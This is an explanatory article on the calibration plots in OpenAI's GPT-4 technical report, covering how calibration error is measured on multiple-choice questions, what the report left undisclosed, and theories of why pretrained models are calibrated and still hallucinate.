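# GPT-4's calibration plot and the loss of calibration in post-training

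## Calibration and how it is measured on multiple-choice questions

GPT-4, the large language model OpenAI released in March 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions after its first stage of training, meaning that its confidence in an answer matched how often that answer was right. The further training that turned it into an assistant made its calibration much worse, as two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show.

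Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration matters when people have to decide which answers to check. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of automated diagnosis, where a case should pass to a human doctor when the network's confidence is low. A hospital can choose a sensible cut-off only if the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

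### From logits to answer probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If four tokens share all the probability and one has a logit 1.95 higher than the other three, which are equal, it gets a probability of 0.70 and the others get 0.10 each. If the gap is 4.57, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01.

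For a multiple-choice question, researchers write out the question and its lettered options, end the prompt with "Answer:", and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, called the answer probabilities. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and the model doesn't need to generate any text. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so researchers may rescale the four to sum to 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that researchers must still make choices, such as which tokens represent an answer, and that these choices affect the measured confidence.

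The questions behind the GPT-4 plots come from MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It contains 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 per subject. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The prompt may include up to five solved examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

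Good calibration on multiple-choice questions depends partly on the lettered format. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic's models, found poorer calibration when a model had to write out the full text of an option instead of its letter. With letters, each option is a single token. Without a visible list of options, the probability of one answer is spread over its paraphrases ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), and no single number represents the model's confidence in it. Good calibration on lettered questions therefore does not guarantee good calibration on free-text answers.

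### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The quantity it minimises is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The product is a base model. Everything after that is post-training, and it comes in several kinds:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss but applies it to example responses, which the model learns to imitate.
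- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's preferences between responses. A separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual algorithm for this step in 2022 and 2023 was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restrains how far each update moves the model.
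- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

For GPT-4, OpenAI named pretraining and RLHF and gave no further details of the training method.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

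Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single answer can be right or wrong but not calibrated or miscalibrated.

Calibration is separate from accuracy, and one can improve while the other gets worse. The same 2017 study compared a small image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer network on the same pictures. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

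Calibration is also separate from discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Two models that each get 70% of questions right can both be perfectly calibrated and still differ in AUROC. Suppose the first has a confidence of 0.70 on every question. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Suppose the second has a confidence of 0.95 on half of the questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.45 on the rest, where it is right 45% of the time. Its AUROC is about 0.80. Adding the same amount to every confidence of a calibrated model makes it miscalibrated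 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

### The calibration plot and the expected calibration error

To build a calibration plot (also called a reliability diagram), a researcher sorts a model's predictions by confidence into bins, often ten. Each bin becomes one point, with the average confidence of its predictions on the horizontal axis and the fraction that were correct on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

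*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes a calibration plot for practice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, so that point is just under the diagonal. Answers from the earlier GPT-3.5 at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Such plots usually don't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far off the diagonal may represent very few questions.

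The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins and $N$ predictions. $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. ECE is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions, so a lower ECE means better calibration.

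Hendrycks and colleagues grouped the answers of GPT-3, a base model, by MMLU subject instead of by confidence. Within a subject, GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points zero-shot and up to 14 few-shot. So pretraining does not automatically produce good calibration on MMLU, at least not in a model that got only 44% of the questions right.

### Top-answer ECE and all-options ECE

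A four-option question yields four probabilities, and measured calibration depends heavily on whether a researcher counts all of them as predictions or only the highest.

Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 0.70 and the other three 0.10 each on every question. The top option is right 70% of the time, and each of the others is right 10% of the time. Every probability matches its frequency, so ECE is 0 whether it is computed over the top option alone or over all four. A sharpened copy of the model, with probability shifted towards the top option, picks the same answers with the same accuracy but gives 0.97 to the top option and 0.01 to each of the others.

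| Prediction | Confidence | Fraction right | Gap | Share of all predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, top option | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Original, other options | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Sharpened copy, top option | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 1/4 |
| Sharpened copy, other options | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 3/4 |

The copy's top-answer ECE is 0.27. Its all-options ECE is half that, 0.27 × 1/4 + 0.09 × 3/4 = 0.135, although the model is the same. The excess confidence in the top option is taken from the other three options, and averaging in their smaller gaps of 0.09 lowers the ECE.

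The two counts also give plots of different shapes. With top answers only, the sharpened copy is a single point below the diagonal. Counting all options adds a second point at the left edge, above the diagonal, because options with a probability of 0.01 are right 10% of the time. Each question's four probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one option is correct, so the average probability and the fraction correct are both 0.25. Overconfidence at the right of an all-options plot therefore always comes with underconfidence somewhere else.

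Some papers compute ECE from only the top answer, and others from all the options. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) criticised standard ECE for covering only the highest probability and proposed a version that covers every class. Kadavath and colleagues included all options in their plots but only the top answer in their ECE figures, because that seemed to be the convention, and they note that this makes the ECE larger. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, computed all-options ECE on MMLU. An ECE of 0.10 in one paper may therefore describe a worse calibrated model than 0.15 in another, and often the two figures are not comparable.

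### Weaknesses of ECE

The measured calibration error also depends on the width of the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose a model is right 68% of the time at a confidence of 0.62 and 62% of the time at 0.68, and uses both equally often. The error is zero with a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, but 0.06 with narrower bins that separate the two confidence levels. However, narrower bins hold fewer predictions, so the accuracy measured in each is noisier.

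Bins can have equal widths (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or equal numbers of predictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that the choice matters most for confident models, because their predictions fall mostly in the last few equal-width bins, which then carry nearly all the weight. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that measures with equal-count bins depend less on the number of bins. Kadavath and colleagues used ten equal-count bins, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten equal-width bins, which is another reason to compare their figures cautiously.

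Small samples bias ECE upwards. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so random noise in a bin's accuracy adds to the total whether it raises or lowers the accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.70 will have an average gap of nearly 0.04 by chance alone, and with ten predictions the gap will be about 0.11. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 test questions, so ten equal-count bins would hold ten questions each. In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the size of the bias varied with the sample and that it was consistently smaller with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins. The bias is minor when ECE is computed over the whole MMLU test set.

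A more basic weakness of ECE is that a useless forecast can get a perfect score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model has a top-answer ECE near 0 if it reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The original model in the worked example does this. All-options ECE doesn't even require an estimate of accuracy, since a model that assigns 0.25 to every letter of every question scores 0.

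The Brier score avoids this. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

If an option is right with true probability $q$ and the model gives it $p$, the expected Brier score is $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, so the expected score is lowest when $p = q$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Over all options, the original model in the example scores 0.120, the sharpened copy 0.144, and the model that puts 0.25 on every option 0.188. That last model ties with the original on ECE and beats the sharpened copy, but it has the worst Brier score of the three. This is surely the right ranking, since the model cannot tell one option from another. However, the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination,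 so a change in it does not show which of the two has changed.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore groups pretraining and SFT as training with a proper loss and treats DPO separately.

### Stated confidence

All the measures so far use the probability the model assigns to an answer as its confidence. A researcher can instead ask the model how sure it is and use its reply, such as "80%" or "fairly confident", which is called stated confidence or, in many papers, verbalized confidence. The same formulas apply once the researcher converts any words to numbers, but the results can be very different.

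Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU using both answer probabilities and stated confidence. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, all-options ECE was 0.057 with answer probabilities, 0.173 with stated percentages and 0.275 with phrases on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Part of the difference may come from the procedure, since the model rated each option separately when stating its confidence but compared all four at once when choosing a letter. Still, a model's answer probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not. The GPT-4 plots use answer probabilities, but someone chatting with an assistant usually sees only its words.

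## What the GPT-4 report measured and what it left out

Figure 8 of the GPT-4 technical report shows two calibration plots side by side, each with one bar per bin. Both use the same subset of MMLU questions. The left plot shows the base model, labeled "model=pre-train", with an ECE of 0.007. The right plot shows the post-trained model, labeled "model=ppo" after the reinforcement learning algorithm, with an ECE of 0.074.

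According to the caption, the bins group the model's confidence "in each of the A/B/C/D choices for each question", so each question contributes four predictions and these are all-options plots. The caption also has "logprob" (log probability) in brackets after "confidence", so OpenAI took the confidence from the model's next-token probabilities rather than asking the model how sure it was.

The ECE rose about tenfold, but from a very low starting point. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an all-options ECE of 0.057 on MMLU for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison is loose because the bins and questions differ, but GPT-4 after post-training was probably not much worse calibrated than some base models. The low ECE in the left-hand plot is at least as unusual as the higher one in the right-hand plot.

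The plots count all four options, but the printed ECE figures may not. Kadavath and colleagues plotted all options and then reported top-answer ECE, and OpenAI could have done the same. If 0.074 is a top-answer ECE, the model's confidence in its chosen answers was off by 7.4 percentage points on average. If it is an all-options ECE, the total error per question is larger. As long as each question's four probabilities sum to 1, the excess probability in overconfident bins equals the shortfall in underconfident ones, so half of the ECE is excess. With four options, the misplaced probability per question is 0.074 × 4 / 2 = 0.148, or about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the base model.

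### Three descriptions of the drop

The plots are in the report's section on limitations, where OpenAI warns that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong in its predictions" and may not double-check its work when a mistake is likely. OpenAI then writes two sentences about calibration, calling the pretrained model "highly calibrated" and reporting that after post-training "the calibration is reduced".

The caption is blunter: "The post-training hurts calibration significantly." OpenAI reported no statistical test, so "significantly" cannot mean statistically significant here. In *GPT-4*, the launch announcement on OpenAI's website, the reduction comes "through our current post-training process". "Current" suggests that OpenAI thought the drop came from its method at the time, which a different method might avoid. Without that word, the sentence in the report reads more like a general fact about post-training.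 The announcement's wording is more accurate because the evidence came from one model and one training process.

All three passages refer to post-training, and none names RLHF as the cause of the calibration loss. The only sign of reinforcement learning is the label "ppo" on the plot.

The passage also conflates two kinds of confidence. A model is confidently wrong in conversation when it writes a false statement without any sign of doubt, but the plots cover only the probabilities the model assigns to answer letters. The base model may well have been confidently wrong in its prose too.

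The post-training that made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable on one test improved its choice of answers on another. In the same section, OpenAI reports results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs questions with false but statistically appealing answers, such as common sayings. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF then improved its score substantially. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data included TruthfulQA questions.

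### Reading the right-hand plot

OpenAI published no table of the bar heights, so readers have to judge them by eye, and early readers interpreted them differently. One thread on social media described the post-trained model as badly calibrated but generally underconfident. A commenter on the forum LessWrong observed that the fit was much better between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. He was replying to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that a model trained for good ratings should put all its probability on the best answer. The commenter did not see why that would leave the lower bins better calibrated.

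Part of the problem is that bars in different parts of an all-options plot mean different things. Only one option can have a probability above 50%, so every prediction in the right half of the plot is for an answer the model chose. If the four probabilities sum to 1, the chosen answer has at least 25%, so every prediction below 25% is for an answer the model rejected.

| Probability of the option | Options in these bins | Bar below the diagonal | Bar above the diagonal |
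| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 50% | Chosen answers only | Chosen answers are right less often than their probability | Chosen answers are right more often than their probability |
| 25% to 50% | Chosen and rejected answers | Unclear which kind is responsible | Unclear which kind is responsible |
| Below 25% | Rejected answers only | The model was too slow to rule options out | The model ruled options out too firmly |

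Bars above the diagonal at the left edge of the plot mean that the model gave too little probability to options that sometimes turned out to be correct. Most people would call that overconfidence, so "underconfident" is a misleading word for it. Readers can therefore describe the same behaviour in opposite terms, depending on whether they look mainly at the left or the right of the plot. With rescaled probabilities, a model cannot be underconfident on average over all the options, because the average probability and the fraction of options that are correct are both 0.25.

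The right half of the plot can show overconfidence in the model's chosen answers, at least for those with probabilities above 50%, but not how common it is, because the plot doesn't give the number of predictions in each bin. If 1% of predictions fall in a bin with a gap of 0.30, that bin adds only 0.003 to the ECE. Post-training tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1, which empties the middle bins, so the bars that look worst may well represent few predictions.

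Overconfidence can also produce only a limited ECE in an accurate model. The base model got 86.4% of MMLU questions right with five solved examples in the prompt. A model with that accuracy would be as overconfident as possible if it always put a probability of 1 on its chosen letter. Its probabilities would then be off by 0.136 for chosen answers and by about 0.045 for each rejected answer, giving an all-options ECE of 0.136 × 1/4 + 0.045 × 3/4 = 0.068, which is lower than the printed figure of 0.074.

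The simplest explanation is that the post-trained model scored lower than 86.4% on this subset. At 85% or below, extreme overconfidence could account for the whole 0.074. But the bars in the middle of the plot indicate that the model did not always give extreme probabilities, so its accuracy would have to be lower still. Alternatively, the model may have been underconfident in some of its chosen answers, or some of its probability may have gone to tokens other than the four letters. If 0.074 is a top-answer ECE, no explanation is needed, because the limit is then 0.136. Given what other studies have found, post-training probably made GPT-4 overconfident on the whole, but the two printed numbers are not enough to establish this.

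### Whether lost accuracy could explain the gap

A model also becomes overconfident if its accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same. Post-training might have made GPT-4 worse at exam questions without sharpening its probabilities.

OpenAI compared the base and RLHF models on the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection, which includes the bar exam and the SAT. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. If confidence had stayed the same, accuracy would have had to fall by about 15 points to produce an ECE of 0.074 across all answer options, or by about 7 points if the figure covers only the top answer. Either drop would be surprising, since the exam average did not fall.

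The comparison is indirect, though. The exams were not MMLU, and OpenAI had the models write an explanation before giving a letter, whereas the calibration plots used the probabilities of the letters. A model whose post-training taught it to explain its answers might do worse when it has to answer with a letter immediately. OpenAI published no accuracy for either model on the subset in the plots, and its headline MMLU score of 86.4% is for the base model only. A large loss of accuracy is unlikely, but a loss of a few points could have contributed to the loss of calibration.

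OpenAI apparently had to work to keep the exam scores equal, since it wrote in the launch announcement that RLHF degrades exam performance "without active effort". It did not describe this effort or mention a similar one to preserve calibration. The drop in calibration in the right-hand plot may therefore reflect what OpenAI was monitoring during post-training as well as the effect of RLHF itself.

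### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Those reasons hardly apply to the number of questions in the calibration test or the text of its prompt. A competitor would have learned very little from these details about how to build GPT-4, and readers would have found the plots much easier to interpret.

OpenAI did not report which MMLU questions it used, or how many. It used only some of the roughly 14,000 in the full test set and gave no reason for doing so. The choice of subjects could matter a great deal, because GPT-3's calibration varied widely between MMLU subjects, and pooling subjects can let overconfidence in one offset underconfidence in another. A low ECE on a subset does not guarantee a low ECE on a single subject, such as law, or on the full test.

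The plots have no error bars either, but the base model's low ECE gives some indication of the sample size, because small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is scored using ten equal-width bins, with 65% of its option probabilities near 0.01, 15% near 0.98, and the rest spread evenly over the bins in between. By chance alone, its all-options ECE would average about 0.028 on 100 questions and 0.009 on 1,000. It would take about 1,600 questions to average 0.007, the base model's ECE. A different spread of probabilities would change these numbers, and OpenAI may have gotten a low ECE by luck, but the subset probably had at least several hundred questions. With that many, noise cannot account for the difference between 0.007 and 0.074. Noise could still move individual bars a lot in the middle of the plot, where the bins hold few predictions, so the exact shape of the right-hand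 plot is less reliable than the overall difference.

OpenAI also did not specify the prompt it used for the calibration plots, including how many solved examples it contained. It used five for its main MMLU score and three for the versions it translated into other languages. Solved examples show a base model what kind of token should follow "Answer:", and GPT-3 was better calibrated with them than without. The base model's ECE of 0.007 is even more impressive if OpenAI gave no examples, but if it gave five, the result may not carry over to questions that users ask without any.

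Some of the rise in ECE after post-training could also come from the prompt format, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. OpenAI trained its chat models on conversations in a special markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. If the calibration test used plain text for both models, the post-trained model had to answer in a format unlike the one it had learned to respond to. If the test used the chat format for the post-trained model, the two plots differ in the prompt as well as in the training.

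OpenAI also did not report whether it rescaled the four letter probabilities to sum to 1. Exactly one option in four is correct, so without rescaling, if an average share $m$ of the probability goes to other tokens, the average confidence is $(1-m)/4$ while the fraction correct is $1/4$. The all-options ECE is then at least $m/4$. The base model's ECE of 0.007 therefore means either that OpenAI rescaled the probabilities or that the four letters together received at least 97% of the total on average. If the post-trained model put 30% of the probability on other tokens, that alone would give an ECE of at least 0.075. This could easily happen if the model often begins its replies with "The correct answer is". The resulting error would look like underconfidence, but it would come from how the model phrases its replies, not from the relative probabilities it gives the options.

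It is also unclear which version of GPT-4 the right-hand plot describes. OpenAI dated the model snapshots it used for the exams, but not those in the calibration plots. It says it spent six months aligning GPT-4 before the launch, so there must have been many post-trained versions. Commenters in *GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion of the launch, noticed that OpenAI dated the end of training to August 2022, seven months before the release, and one asked whether the released model was still the August one. The plot may show the model released in March 2023, as claims about the calibration of "ChatGPT with GPT-4" assume, or an earlier experiment.

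The report gives ECE figures but doesn't mention temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and leaves their order unchanged. In the earlier worked example, dividing the sharpened copy's logits by about 2.35 restores the original probabilities and their perfect calibration. GPT-4's post-training may only have made the probabilities too extreme, which temperature scaling could correct. Anthropic had already found in 2022 that a temperature adjustment largely repaired the calibration of one of its RLHF models. But GPT-4's post-training may also have damaged the ranking of answers, which no temperature could repair. OpenAI did not report an ECE after temperature scaling, an AUROC or a Brier score, so readers cannot tell from the plots which of these happened.

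Perhaps the most important gap is that OpenAI plotted calibration only before and after post-training, so the rise in calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 is the combined effect of every step in between. A model that has been through PPO has usually been through SFT first, and OpenAI mentions adding SFT data in areas it wanted to improve. The "ppo" label on the second plot therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning caused the whole rise. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4 classifiers supplied a reward in addition to the one for matching human preferences, for example when the model refused a harmful request in the desired style or answered a harmless one. A third plot, of the model after SFT and before PPO, would have shown how much of the rise came before reinforcement learning.

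## Why a pretrained model's answer probabilities match its accuracy

Any calibration a base model has is a by-product of minimising log loss, because pretraining does not measure calibration or reward it directly.

### Why log loss favours true probabilities

Suppose a model has to predict whether the next token after "Answer:" will be B. Among all the contexts that look alike to the model, B comes next in a fraction $q$, and the model gives B a probability of $p$. The log loss is $-\log p$ when B comes next and $-\log(1-p)$ when anything else does, so the expected loss and its slope are

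$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$. This makes log loss a proper scoring rule. If $q$ is 0.70, the expected loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.70$ and 1.07 at $p = 0.97$ (using natural logarithms). Overconfidence can raise the loss sharply because the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero. The same result holds for probabilities over four answer letters or a whole vocabulary.

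The 70% comes from the model's limited ability to tell questions apart. Each question in the training text comes with one answer and no probability, so a model that could tell all the questions apart would do best by giving each answer a probability of 1. The actual model can't distinguish the questions where B is right from similar ones where B is wrong, so the best single probability for the whole group is the fraction where B is right.

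### Predicting text and predicting the truth

This derivation applies to the next token in the training text, which may not be the correct answer. If 80% of the web pages that discuss a question repeat the same mistake, a model minimises its loss by giving the mistake a probability of 0.8. The model is then badly miscalibrated about the world, even though its probabilities match what people write. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining imitates human writing and that they could not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

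Predicting what a document says is much closer to predicting what is true when the document contains exam questions. The answer given to a multiple-choice question has usually been copied from an answer key, and most answer keys are right, so a model that predicts the key well also predicts the correct answer. If this is why base models are calibrated on exams, their calibration should depend on how much the prompt looks like an exam, and Kadavath and colleagues found that it does.

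### Anthropic's base models

Their study, published in July 2022, tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). The models had the same design and were each trained on 850 billion tokens. The tests included MMLU, TruthfulQA, LogiQA's logic questions, QuALITY's reading comprehension questions, and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests by many contributors.

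With lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, which was difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. Larger models were also more accurate, but accuracy doesn't seem to explain the better calibration, since Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-bench tasks.

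The good calibration on TruthfulQA is the most informative of these results, because the benchmark's false answers are claims that people often write. A model that repeated popular claims would be overconfident in them. Kadavath and colleagues also saw no sign that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options. The exam format probably shifts the model's prediction from what people generally say to what an answer key would mark correct.

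When the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help. The new option requires a model to judge whether any of the other answers is correct, as well as how they compare with each other.

That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same model was well calibrated, except for overconfidence near the extremes, when the researchers showed it one proposed answer at a time and asked whether the answer was true or false. Kadavath and colleagues called the bias against "none of the above" surprising and did not explain it. The two results show that a base model can be miscalibrated on one wording of a question and well calibrated on another.

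### The rescaling argument

Log loss is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities, but no language model reaches that minimum, and getting only part of the way there does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped probability curve to data. Two equally common classes of observations are spread evenly, the first between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, where they overlap, both classes are equally likely, but the S-shaped curve can't stay flat there. Where it gives the second class a probability of 70%, the true frequency is 50%, and where it gives 90%, the true frequency is 100%. A model that always gave 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher log loss.

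The curve is miscalibrated because it is too rigid for its errors to be corrected. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its loss. If predictions made with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, relabelling them as 60% lowers the loss, because the loss is proper. If they are right 70% of the time, no other label does better. A predictor can therefore be calibrated even when it lacks much of the relevant information.

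A large neural network can remap its outputs with only a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect thorough training to have already produced any remapping that would improve the outputs, though they offer this as a heuristic, not a theorem.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar argument for language models. They pick out the set $A$ of responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let $\hat{p}(A)$ be the total probability the model gives to this set and $p(A)$ the set's actual share of the training distribution. Now multiply the probability of every response in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale everything to sum to 1. Without a prompt, the loss becomes

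$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(s\,\hat{p}(A) + 1 - \hat{p}(A)\bigr)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$. Kalai and colleagues call the size of this slope $\delta$. If the model gives the set a probability of 0.8 and its actual share is 0.7, then $\delta$ is 0.1, and a factor of about 0.58 would correct the mismatch and lower the loss. As long as the network can represent such a simple change, training should already have made it, so $\delta$ should be close to zero.

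The argument also works with prompts, but the calibration it establishes is weak. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible wrong responses, or one third for a four-option question. A small $\delta$ means only that the total probability the model puts on letters it gives more than one third, averaged over questions, is close to the fraction of questions whose correct letter is among them. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on half of the questions and is right on 80% of them, and gives it 0.6 on the other half and is right on 70% of them. The other letters stay below one third. Average probability and average accuracy are both 0.75, so $\delta$ is 0, but the top-answer ECE is 0.10.

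Kalai and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster. A very weak test requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. Another test requires a match over all the days when the forecast was above some threshold, and $\delta$ measures the mismatch on this test. Full calibration requires a match at every forecast level, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The rescaling argument could be repeated for narrower sets, such as all responses with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95, and each repetition would rule out another kind of miscalibration. But each also assumes that the network can represent a more specific correction and that training has found it. The argument gives a reason to expect a low ECE in a base model, but it does not predict a value as low as GPT-4's 0.007.

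### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Even full calibration does not make a model's statements reliable. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated on individual tokens but produce mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore defined calibration over the facts in a text instead of its tokens. They showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, a model calibrated in this sense must invent certain kinds of facts at roughly the rate at which such facts appear only once in its training data.

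The result covers arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model with no information about a person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365. But if it has to produce a date, that date will almost certainly be wrong, and the answer alone won't show how uncertain the model was.

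### From tokens to meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, an Apple study, extends the theory to free-text answers, where one answer can have many wordings. The researchers sample many answers to each question and group those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They take the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, and count the model as right if that group's answer is correct.

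Suppose a model has 70% confidence in this sense on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making every wording of its most likely answer a little less likely. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. But a language model writes one token at a time. To make all "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the answer or its wording is fixed. It can do this only if it can already estimate how often it will answer "Paris".

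The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the correct answer. Lettered questions meet this condition because the first token is the whole answer. Only the equivalence between calibration and the absence of helpful corrections has a full proof. The researchers assumed that pretraining makes all the easy corrections. For the token-by-token step, they proved that a small addition to the network could represent the correction, but not that training would find it.

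They tested the theory on open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, including the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The questions came from two trivia and factual datasets and two mathematics datasets. Each prompt contained five examples, and they drew 50 answers per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated, and, as the theory predicts, it made little difference whether they answered in a word or a full sentence.

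Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering the mathematics questions. A model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration here. The models were underconfident, though the theory did not predict the direction of the error. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most common answer was almost always correct but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 samples give the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones, confidence is 0.6 even though the most common answer is right.

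The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen models to predict the model's own answer distribution from the question. Where the add-on did this well, the model's calibration error was low. This supports the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style. The add-on mostly did badly on those with step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation may partly reflect the difference between answering immediately and reasoning first.

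Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, the Apple researchers found that calibration did not improve with model size. Both results could be right, since the two studies measured different things. Small models may be poor at matching an option's content to its letter, which lettered questions require and open questions do not.

### What the arguments assume about training

All of these arguments assume that training removes miscalibration whenever a simple correction would lower the loss. But the gain from a correction shrinks with the square of the error. Correcting a confidence of 0.70 to a true 0.60 lowers the log loss by about 0.023 per prediction, while correcting 0.61 to 0.60 lowers it by about 0.0002. Exam answers are also rare in ordinary text. If one training token in a million were the answer to an exam question, fixing a ten-point error on all of them would lower the average loss by roughly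 0.00000002. Training seems unlikely to respond to such a small gain. Calibration on MMLU more likely comes from something the model learns across all kinds of text, such as giving moderate probabilities when the evidence is weak. The theory does not explain how that carries over to exams.

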